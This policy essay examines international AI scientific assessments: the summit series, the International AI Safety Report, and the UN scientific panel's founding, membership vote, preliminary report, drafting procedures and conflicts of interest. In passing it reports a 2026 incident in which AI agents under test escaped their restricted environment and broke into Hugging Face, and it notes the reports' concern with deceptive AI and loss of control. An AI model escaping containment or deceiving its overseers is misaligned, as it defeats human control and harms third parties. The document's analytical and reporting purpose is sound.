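The summit titles changed from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. On a favourable reading, the later hosts corrected an agenda set by a small group of mostly rich countries. Of the 87 countries on the New Delhi list, 27 had a nominee on the Report's panel in 2026. Many of the other 60 are developing countries, whose governments have more immediate reasons to care about computing power, skills and languages than about the newest American or Chinese model. In his foreword to the Report, Vaishnaw writes that safety for the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential.

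The UN's consultations support this account of what governments want. Organisers received over 1,500 written submissions before the Global Dialogue. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Some of the added subjects also bear directly on safety. In New Delhi, organisations voluntarily committed to building better data sets and benchmarks for under-represented languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Developers who test a model only in English may learn little about how it behaves in Hindi or Swahili.

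The less favourable reading is that governments gained wider participation by accepting weaker commitments. In January 2025, before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) warned that competing initiatives could draw political attention away from the summits and cause their focus to drift. The paper accepted that France's wider agenda might be more inclusive, but raised the concern that it would bring in a much larger group of technology companies and entangle the summits in older disputes, such as those over social media. Bengio was one of the paper's many co-authors and has an obvious interest in summits that give the Report prominence, although the paper notes that not all of its co-authors agreed with every recommendation.

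The critics are right about the wording of the declarations. In the Seoul declaration, governments said they intended to use the Report to guide their policies. In New Delhi, a much larger group agreed only that understanding security "remains important". To show that states have accepted the Report as a basis for policy, a regulator has to cite the Seoul document, which predates both full editions.

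It is less clear that the wider agenda caused governments to abandon the Report. Ten of the eleven Seoul signatories still had nominees on the panel in 2026. Most of the countries that joined later had never promised to use the Report, so they had no commitment to weaken. The United States, the one government that did leave, is a poor example of the critics' point, since its officials want more attention to growth and adoption, as India did, and endorsed the New Delhi text. A change of policy in Washington explains its departure better than the choices of the French and Indian hosts do.

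The Report may also have influence that does not appear in declarations. In a closed discussion in July 2026, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, policy experts saw growing agreement about AI risks across international meetings and attributed it partly to the Report and the UN panel's work. This is only the impression of an anonymous group, but it fits Bengio's view that informal coordination matters. Most governments that helped to set up the Report still accept it enough to take part, but few have promised to act on it.

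### Proposals for a permanent structure and the Geneva summit

Each host so far has largely been free to set its summit's agenda. Velasco and colleagues proposed two tracks to preserve some of that freedom while protecting the work on advanced AI, which they defined as systems at least as capable as the most powerful ones available. The first track would cover only the governance of advanced AI, and its members would be countries with significant AI capabilities, major developers within their borders, or relevant expertise or regulation. Leading AI companies would also take part, possibly as observers. The second track would be open to many more countries and would cover AI in the public interest, with an agenda set by the host.

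The rest of the plan was meant to provide continuity:

- Summits would stay annual, with smaller meetings of ministers and technical experts in between.
- Countries in the first track would bid to host and vote on the bids two years ahead, rotating between regions where possible.
- The previous, current and next hosts would work together as a "troika" on an agenda covering several years.
- A small core of secretariat staff would stay from one summit to the next, alongside staff chosen by each host.

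Such a core team might also have offered the Report a longer-term home than a British government department. However, the two-track plan would make the first track easier to manage by leaving out most countries, largely those that the Paris and New Delhi summits brought in. Velasco and colleagues also recommended that any political declarations concentrate on the first track. Such a declaration would probably give the Report more weight than the New Delhi text did, but fewer governments would have had a say in it. The plan also depends on the countries with the most advanced AI wanting to take part, which looked more likely in January 2025 than it does now.

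Governments have so far adopted at most small parts of this. Hosts are now known further in advance. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that Switzerland would host in 2027 and said he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028.

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) gives the summit's two priorities as promoting AI as a driver of prosperity for all and fostering its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The Swiss government also wants to establish "stable and effective processes for international dialogue", which is closer to the aims of Velasco and colleagues than anything in the New Delhi declaration. The government has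 appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry out these plans under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports that the budget is about 6 million Swiss francs and that sponsors are not to have undue influence.

The return of the word "safe" is mildly encouraging for the Report, although neither priority mentions a scientific assessment. The date could cause a problem because Geneva is sixteen months after New Delhi. If the writers again time an edition for the summit, regulators will have to rely on the February 2026 edition and any updates for longer than they relied on its predecessor. The UN's second Global Dialogue is also due in New York in May 2027, with a new report from the UN panel, so governments will probably have another scientific assessment a month before they meet in Geneva.

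## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The UN panel has a firmer legal basis than the Report, which was launched by a summit chair's statement. The General Assembly, where all 193 UN member states have a vote, created the panel by resolution and requires an annual report from it. This should help with acceptance, the first premise of the argument. However, the panel began with a public dispute over its membership, and its members had to write their first report very quickly.

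### From the advisory body to resolution 79/325

The idea of a UN panel appeared in the interim report of the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts the Secretary-General had convened. By August 2024, as Pouget and colleagues note, negotiators had put a similar proposal into drafts of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. The drafts described annual scientific assessments of AI's risks. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, governments adopted the Compact at the Summit of the Future in September 2024 and committed to setting up the panel. They also agreed to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss policy.

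Negotiations over the details, led by Spain and Costa Rica, took another eleven months. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote, as no government, including that of the United States, called for one at that stage.

Under the resolution, the panel synthesises existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, a wider scope than the risk assessments in the 2024 drafts. It must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and can add thematic briefs on narrower subjects. The 40 members serve for three years and elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The co-chairs present the annual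 report at the Dialogue and can discuss their work with the General Assembly up to twice a year.

The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting will consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, for use in a review of the Compact. This is the closest the resolution comes to turning the panel's findings into shared rules, but it does not make the understandings binding.

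The same review could change the panel itself. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. Participants in the closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said that the panel has a three-year remit but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. The resolution does not clearly set that limit, since it convenes the Dialogue annually but fixes the occasion only for the first two meetings. The Assembly could alter or end the arrangement before the first members' terms expire in February 2029, which matters to regulators who want to refer to future UN reports.

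### What the military exclusion removes

The panel may not deal with military AI, and this limit became stricter during the negotiations. The June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), states that the resolution itself "focuses on artificial intelligence in the non-military domain", which might have left the panel some freedom to discuss military uses where they affected civilians. The 17 July draft extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the General Assembly kept that wording.

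The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI leaves out military applications and lethal autonomous weapons. It also treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate where it concerns the military domain. Misuse by non-state actors is within the mandate, but the panel lists it among the gaps in the evidence. The panel writes that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic remain poorly understood.

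The panel's scope leaves out the possibility that a state uses AI to improve its own chemical or biological weapons. This exclusion is scientifically awkward, because a model that can help a terrorist group modify a pathogen can also help a military laboratory, and a test of the model's knowledge would be relevant to both. The two cases also differ in ways that need study, since a state can supply the trained staff and equipment that a small group lacks. A government that wants an assessment of the whole risk will have to look beyond the UN panel, for example to the Report, which covers biological and chemical weapons.

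The panel draws no such explicit line for cyberattacks, although states carry those out too. Its preliminary report has a long box on how Anthropic's Mythos model found old flaws in operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security.

Secretary-General Guterres renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons when he opened the first Dialogue in July 2026, although neither the Dialogue nor the panel is allowed to take up military AI.

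### How the UN chose 40 members

The resolution required an open call for candidates, with published criteria. The Secretary-General then had to recommend 40 people for their expertise, balancing regions, genders and levels of technological development, and giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations. Governments could therefore nominate candidates but were not guaranteed a seat, whereas every participating government has one nominee on the Report's Expert Advisory Panel. The resolution also barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation.

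More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, including Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Most members are AI specialists, but the panel also includes economists, doctors and a philosopher.

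Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not name any interest that would disqualify a candidate, which became a problem when the Assembly voted on the list.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The United States had requested the recorded vote. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), an account by a UN information centre, summarises what each side said.

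The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, the United States also would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and it thought the panel's selection was not transparent.

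The first of these arguments does not fit the panel well, since the panel cannot regulate and may not even recommend regulation. It applies better to the Dialogue, although so far the Dialogue can produce only discussion and summaries. The complaint about transparency is stronger. The UN published the number of candidates and named the bodies that reviewed them, but the resolution did not require the Secretary-General to explain why he chose these 40, about 1.5% of the candidates.

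Ukraine supported the creation of the panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee. Its representative said the nominee had close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject one candidate without opposing the other 39, which probably explains why it abstained.

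Supporters of the panel also made demands. The British representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish these procedures. The representative of Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, including Canada, South Korea and Ukraine, called on members to uphold the panel's scientific excellence and independence. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, wanted international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. It also regretted that anyone had called a vote. China, speaking for itself, wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

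In Cash and colleagues' terms, the British and European requests concerned credibility and legitimacy, because they were about how the panel would work. China's request was mainly about salience. A ministry with few AI specialists and no large data centres will get little use from even a careful assessment if it covers only the most advanced models. The panel can satisfy both sets of requests, but each subject it adds takes up the time of the same 40 people.

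### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. In those three months or so, its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Ressa said at the launch that they had written the text in "about a month and a half" and that its figures ran through May, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*. Bengio and his co-authors had about six months to write the interim edition of the Report, which covered a narrower subject.

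The panel has no dedicated budget. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to support it from existing resources and encouraged voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations, which must be made public. The donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The secretariat writes that the panel could not have done its work without their contributions. The panel depends less on any one sponsor than the Report does, but a donor can still stop paying at any time. The resolution also allows AI companies to contribute, though none is listed as a donor.

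The preliminary report covers seven areas:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

The Report either never covered several of these subjects in depth or no longer covers them. For example, the panel cites an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than students without AI, but they did worse when the researchers later tested what they had learned. A tutoring system that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the harm to learning. The panel also reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern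 Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry in that region would probably find this more useful than another test of whether a model can solve olympiad problems.

#### What the panel cannot yet conclude

The panel lists seven areas where it cannot draw confident conclusions: biological and chemical misuse, economic productivity, jobs, the environment, the AI supply chain, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and long-term effects on individuals and societies.

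The evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed. In one American study, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel suggests that different institutions may lead to different outcomes. Economic forecasts differ even more widely. One conservative estimate is that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, whereas in one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold and real wages fall sharply.

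The panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found little evidence about how well they work in practice. This is the most important gap for regulators. They could use the preliminary report to show that a harm exists, but would find much less in it to show that a particular kind of rule reduces the harm.

#### How neutral the text is

At the launch, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role and would politicise its work and damage its ability to provide scientific evidence. Ressa said this restraint made the findings usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

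The text is less restrained than those answers suggest. The panel says that companies need "legal incentives" to develop safer systems, and that the most urgent shift in governance is "from content moderation to system architecture". It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. These passages are in effect recommendations, though too general to enact, and the last one favours the UN, the panel's own organisation. A company challenging a regulator's use of the preliminary report could cite them as evidence that the panel had exceeded its mandate.

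### Reception in Geneva and afterwards

At the launch of the preliminary report, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know," according to UN News (2026). Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

The policy experts who met later that month, in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, had mixed but on balance favourable reactions. Several thought the preliminary report had helped the UN to move beyond capacity-building into safety and security. More than one saw the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and thought the way forward unclear, given a change of leadership at the UN and the state of relations between the major powers. These experts' views are weak evidence of what governments concluded.

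The Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation, was much harsher. It called the panel redundant, saying UNESCO and the ITU already covered the same subjects, and described the preliminary report as a "citation collage" that reached no real conclusions. It also wanted the panel to make the ownership of AI by a few companies, and those companies' business model, its central finding.

The charge of duplication is fairly weak as it stands. The foundation does not identify any UNESCO or ITU publication with the same function, and the panel describes itself as the only standing UN mechanism with a mandate for regular scientific assessment of AI. The two agencies also helped to review the candidates, and their staff served as rapporteurs for the preliminary report, so they look more like partners than competitors. But the criticism has some merit, because the UN is paying for at least part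 of the panel's support out of resources that its existing bodies also need.

The complaint about ownership is partly a disagreement about the panel's job. The panel reports that 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector, and it describes at length how this concentrates power. Its mandate does not let it answer the political question of whether governments should respond by changing who owns AI. The foundation accepts that the science is real and attributes inaction to a lack of political will.

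The panel plans to cover some subjects in more depth in thematic briefs. It has named the environment, child safety, and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects, along with uses of AI in areas such as courts and financial markets. Tanner and colleagues expected the first three before the next annual report in May 2027. A brief on governance instruments could matter most to regulators, because it would address the gap that now limits their use of the panel's work.

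### Whether two international assessments are needed

The more serious overlap is with the Report. Pouget and colleagues considered this problem in August 2024, before either body had its present form, and proposed two separate assessments. They drew on a workshop held that July by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and an Oxford research group.

The UN would run the slower assessment, over a cycle of several years. Scientists and government representatives would write it together, much as they do at the IPCC. It would cover a wide range of risks and benefits, so that every government would find something important to it. Pouget and colleagues thought the process would be valuable in itself, because officials who have negotiated a text are more likely to act on it. They accepted that the IPCC model might be too ambitious and suggested a looser alternative from the UN's biodiversity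 body, where governments help to decide the scope of an assessment but scrutinise its summary in less detail than at the IPCC.

Independent scientists would lead the faster assessment, which would appear every year, cover only the risks of advanced AI, and have a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues saw drawbacks in all three candidates for host: the network of AI safety institutes had an uncertain future, the OECD was somewhat exclusive, and the International Science Council had weaker funding.

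| | Proposed UN assessment | UN panel in 2026 | Proposed expert assessment | The Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Scientists with government representatives | 40 independent experts | Independent scientists | Independent scientists |
| Pace | Several years | Annual | Annual | Roughly annual, with updates |
| Scope | Wide range of risks and benefits | Opportunities, risks and impacts, except military | Risks of advanced AI | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI |
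| Home | UN | UN, subject to review | Permanent institution | UK AI Security Institute, with Mila |

The Report has developed roughly as the proposal suggested, except that it still has no permanent host institution. The UN panel has the scope that Pouget and colleagues wanted, but not the pace or the role for governments. There are now two groups of scientists that both aim to report about once a year, instead of one political process and one scientific process.

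Pouget and colleagues had advised against this. They warned that a purely technical UN process led by scientists could dilute the content on AI risks and lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. So far, the content on risks has been only partly diluted. The executive summary of the preliminary report includes loss of control, deceptive behaviour by AI systems and cyberattacks, despite the wider scope. But the panel covers all seven areas in fewer than 50 pages before the references, about a third of the number of pages the Report gives to emerging risks alone, so it has much less room to explain how strong the evidence is.

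The warning about legitimacy was largely right. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members, but governments did not approve the preliminary report. A regulator can therefore cite the report as the work of experts whom 117 governments voted to appoint, which is a weaker claim than that its own government has accepted the findings.

Bengio defended this choice at the launch, when a journalist compared the panel with the IPCC. He argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. People with experience of that process had advised the panel to keep facts and preferences separate.

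He was probably right for 2026, whatever the merits of the IPCC model in general. The United States had voted against appointing the panel's members, and line-by-line approval would have given American officials many opportunities to delay or weaken the text. The panel would then have had no report ready for Geneva, and perhaps none for years. The drawback is that governments discuss the findings at the Dialogue but do not have to accept any of them.

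#### One scientist in both bodies

Pouget and colleagues wanted the two assessments to coordinate, for instance by sharing advisers, experts or staff, but warned that too close a connection could slow or compromise the expert report. In practice, the two are connected through Bengio, who chairs the Report and co-chairs the UN panel. One advantage is that he knows what each body plans to cover, and he has given the UN panel's work as a reason for narrowing the Report's scope. Another is that the two bodies are less likely to contradict each other by accident.

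However, the arrangement makes agreement between the two reports less informative. Participants in the July discussion noticed that the reports share concerns, including those about labour markets, biosecurity and individual autonomy, and that both find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. But the UN panel cites Bengio and colleagues for several of its main claims, including the evidence dilemma, the advantage companies have over governments in knowing their own systems, and the inadequacy of current governance instruments, so its support for those claims is only partly independent.

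Bengio's influence on the UN panel is limited. The other members elected him, he shares the chair with Ressa, and the text needed broad agreement among 40 people, most of whom work on subjects other than extreme risks. Ressa said this pushed the text towards the centre and that the result was the minimum they could all support. Still, a government or company that distrusts Bengio's judgement has a reason to discount both assessments, and a mistake of his could more easily appear in both.

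The main argument for keeping two assessments is that they cover different subjects. The Report can examine a few fast-moving risks in detail. The UN panel covers privacy, discrimination and the environment, which the Report dropped in February 2026. It also covers languages and development, which matter more to many of the governments that joined the summits after Bletchley. A single report on all these subjects would be either very long or very shallow. Having two bodies also provides a backup, since the Report depends on British support and the General Assembly could end the UN panel's mandate.

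The case is weaker for subjects that both bodies cover, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. On these, the UN panel adds more political weight than evidence, and a regulator defending a technical decision would usually do better to cite the Report. The panel could avoid much of this overlap by openly relying on the Report for those risks and focusing on what the Report leaves out. Military AI would still be a gap, because the Report's interim edition also left it out.

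## Who decides what the reports say

A government can have the power to pick the people who work on a scientific assessment, to instruct them, or to approve the text. State nomination requires only the first of these powers. The difference matters for acceptance, the first premise of the argument, because a government that approves a sentence has accepted it, but one that only nominated an adviser may disagree with the whole report.

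| | The Report | The IPCC | The UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking people | The UK chose the Chair, the Chair chooses the writers, and governments nominate advisers | Governments and organisations nominate authors, and a bureau selects them | The Secretary-General recommends members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Instructing them | No rule against instructing nominees | Authors work independently, but delegates at the approval stage speak for governments | Members promise not to accept instructions |
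| Approving the text | The Chair | Governments, for the policymakers' summary | The panel itself |
| Showing dissent | Footnote or appendix, under the 2024 rules | Standard terms for uncertainty, alternative interpretations and attached comments | A general disclaimer |

### From draft to final wording

#### The Report

The UK Government set out the Report's procedure in February 2024, formally for the first report only:

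1. The Chair decides the scope and appoints the writers and senior advisers, with advice from the secretariat.
2. The Expert Advisory Panel meets at least twice, with the Chair presiding, and comments on drafts.
3. The secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the edits.
4. The Chair and the secretariat try to bring the nominees to a consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides.
5. The nominees receive a near-final version, and those who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

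The Chair must therefore try to reach consensus, but he can publish without it. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, was the only one to record a dissent in the interim edition. Bengio and colleagues write that the team producing the 2026 edition considered reviewers' feedback and incorporated it "where appropriate". Their description of the process does not mention footnotes or an appendix for dissent, so it is unclear whether nominees could still record it.

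The 2024 rules call the nominees "representatives" and do not say whether governments may instruct them. About half of the countries' nominees on the British government's July 2025 list for the *International AI Safety Report* worked for a ministry or another government body. Singapore's nominee, for example, was a senior official at its media and technology regulator, while China's was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. An official probably follows the ministry's position when commenting on a draft. The harm to the Report's independence is limited, because the Chair can reject the comment.

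#### The IPCC

Governments have much more power over the IPCC. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, and Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, describe the main steps:

1. A plenary of all member states sets the rules, including those on conflicts of interest, and governments help to define the questions.
2. Governments and organisations nominate experts. A bureau selects the authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines.
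3. The authors discuss the evidence in three working groups and seek agreement without voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to likelihood scales, and they may set out alternative interpretations.
4. Outside reviewers and governments comment on several drafts.
5. Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

A government's nominee to the IPCC can become an author, whereas a nominee to the Report's advisory panel only comments. The IPCC's scientists are responsible for the evidence and conclusions, but governments have to agree on the wording of the part that officials are most likely to read.

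#### The UN panel

The UN panel has the strictest rule on taking instructions. Its members are formally UN "experts on mission". According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Governments do not approve the text. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and the founding resolution contains no approval stage.

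The resolution also contains no procedure for writing a report or settling a dispute. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text instead. This left the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to work out the rules, whereas at the IPCC the member states set the rules.

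The preliminary report's disclaimer describes the result as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. It also says that the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". The disclaimer does not specify how many of the 40 members must support a finding before the panel can publish it.

### A hypothetical objection

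In a hypothetical case, a draft contains the sentence "Reliable methods for controlling autonomous AI are lacking." An expert nominated by a government thinks this is too strong, because developers can already restrict an AI agent's internet access, monitor its actions and require human approval for risky steps. She wants the sentence to say that such methods "remain underdeveloped".

For the Report, she would send this comment to the secretariat and could raise it at a meeting of the Expert Advisory Panel. The writers might accept her wording or add a sentence on the methods that exist. If they refused and the Chair agreed with them, "are lacking" would stay. Under the 2024 rules, she could then ask for a footnote recording her dissent. A regulator who reads the published sentence can infer that the Chair and the writers considered it a fair summary of the evidence, but not that the nominee's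 government agrees. The absence of a footnote is weak evidence that she agreed, since she may have objected and then decided that a public dissent was not worth the trouble.

If the IPCC covered AI, scientists in a working group would discuss the evidence and could express their uncertainty on a standard scale. Their findings would then go to government delegates, one of whom might insist on the words "remain underdeveloped" in the summary. A regulator could tell a court that his own government had accepted the published wording, which is a strong reply to anyone who calls it the opinion of a few scientists. But he would have to compare the summary with the underlying chapter to see whether the delegates had weakened the finding.

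On the UN panel, someone who disagreed with a sentence could object only if she were one of the 40 members, and she would speak for herself. The other members might persuade her, change the sentence, or leave it alone and rely on the disclaimer. A regulator reading the report could infer that the members broadly agreed with it as a whole, but could not tell whether 39 of them supported that sentence or only 25.

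The real preliminary report contains both versions. In the executive summary, the panel writes that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems "are lacking", while in the section on governance it writes that they "remain underdeveloped". The difference may be an editing accident, and there is no sign that a member objected. But if a regulator quotes the summary, a company's lawyers will probably quote the governance section, and the panel's procedures provide no way to decide which wording its members meant. Under any of the three procedures, the sentence also describes the state of a field and does not show that a particular company's controls are inadequate.

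### The power of the Chair and the secretariats

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, observe that the UN panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. They object that the panel has not explained how it selected and ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether a risk is prominent because of the evidence or because of who sits on the panel. They do not question those members' integrity.

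This objection is stronger against the Report, although Tucker and colleagues do not discuss it. Bengio is one of 40 members of the UN panel, but as Chair of the Report he has the final say over its scope and wording. The United Nations' *Panel Members* notes that he is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI designs. In 2024 Seoighe complained that the tone was excessively negative. This would be expected if Bengio's own worries had shaped the text, though a single nominee's opinion is weak evidence.

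There is also evidence against the suspicion. The senior advisers to the 2026 edition include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but also Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic of such predictions. The January 2025 edition reported disagreement about loss of control, the risk most associated with Bengio. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, it stated that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because of its severity. A Chair who wanted only to raise the alarm would probably have left this disagreement out. Still, the Chair appoints the advisers and approves the wording, so these safeguards depend largely on his choices.

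The secretariats raise a similar problem. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the UN panel's scientific work and its secretariat, because the secretariat is part of the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy mandate. Oweke reports that governments had been unwilling to give that office the job and wanted to involve a wider group of UN agencies. The office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The office's head, Amandeep Gill, was also the UN's nominee on the Report's advisory panel in July 2025.

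Most of the Report's secretariat staff work at the UK AI Security Institute. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises the Chair on which writers to appoint and how to make the text suitable for policymakers, and it coordinates the edits. Each task gives staff a chance to influence the content. The Institute also tests AI models, so it has an interest in what the Report concludes about government testing.

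Both bodies have some protection against secretariat influence. The Report's Chair can overrule his secretariat. On the UN panel, the staff who help with drafting work for the United Nations University but answer to the panel on content. Neither Tucker and colleagues nor Oweke gives an example of a secretariat changing a finding. The main concern is that an outsider could not detect such a change, because the published accounts of both processes do not show who made which edits.

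### Industry ties and undisclosed interests

According to Oweke, four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, is a member of the panel.

Excluding such people would deprive the panel of knowledge about the leading systems that outsiders do not have. The United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific bodies of this kind draw on private-sector insights while avoiding conflicts of interest. The CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, wanted the panel to include experts with views on "pro-innovation approaches" to governance. Companies could therefore also complain that the panel is unrepresentative, for the opposite reason.

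The main safeguard is the rule that members must disclose their interests. However, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires only donors' contributions to be published, and it does not specify when a member should withdraw from a discussion. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of interest from individual members in the preliminary report. The panel named its donors there but did not disclose how much they gave or any conditions they attached.

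Other bodies handle conflicts of interest better. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN panel publish full declarations and set up a committee with rules on when members must step aside.

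The issue became more urgent in September 2026, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose systems it assesses. A financial tie does not show that anyone altered a finding, but a company's competitors, or a campaign group that thinks a regulator has been too lenient, could use the allegation to attack a decision based on the panel's work. Published declarations of interest would let readers judge such claims.

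Companies have a smaller formal role in the Report. None of the writers of the 2026 edition lists an affiliation with a developer of leading AI models, and the companies that review it can only comment. However, several writers work for organisations devoted to AI safety or governance, such as SaferAI, Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose work matters more if the risks are large. This is a weaker conflict of interest than having a product to sell, but a sceptical company would still raise it.

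### Which risks and whose priorities

Tucker and colleagues argue that the preliminary report covers catastrophic risks much more thoroughly than the harms and inequalities that existing AI systems cause. Pouget and colleagues had feared that catastrophic risks would get less thorough coverage than existing harms.

The preliminary report only partly supports Tucker and colleagues. The panel devotes whole sections to human rights, culture and child safety. It reports, for instance, that about 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls, and that studies of chatbots used for mental health found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. But the panel's choice of subject for its first thematic brief strengthens their case. The panel passed over the subjects it had suggested in July. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports that the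 brief of 21 September 2026 dealt instead with the loss of human control over AI agents.

The obvious reason for the change was that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The panel would have looked irrelevant if it had ignored this for months. The brief is therefore not proof that the panel is biased towards extreme risks, but the choice would be easier to defend if the panel had published its criteria.

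The Report is easier to criticise for favouring extreme risks because its scope has been narrower since February 2026. It does state this limit openly.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" avoids mentioning the people who develop and train them. In his view, this apparently neutral wording is political, because governments that borrow it may also lose sight of who is accountable. He acknowledges that the panel elsewhere identifies design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm. A regulator could quote that passage when assigning responsibility to a company, so the definition is probably less damaging than he suggests. His criticism is still a good reason not to copy the definition into a law.

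#### Poorer countries

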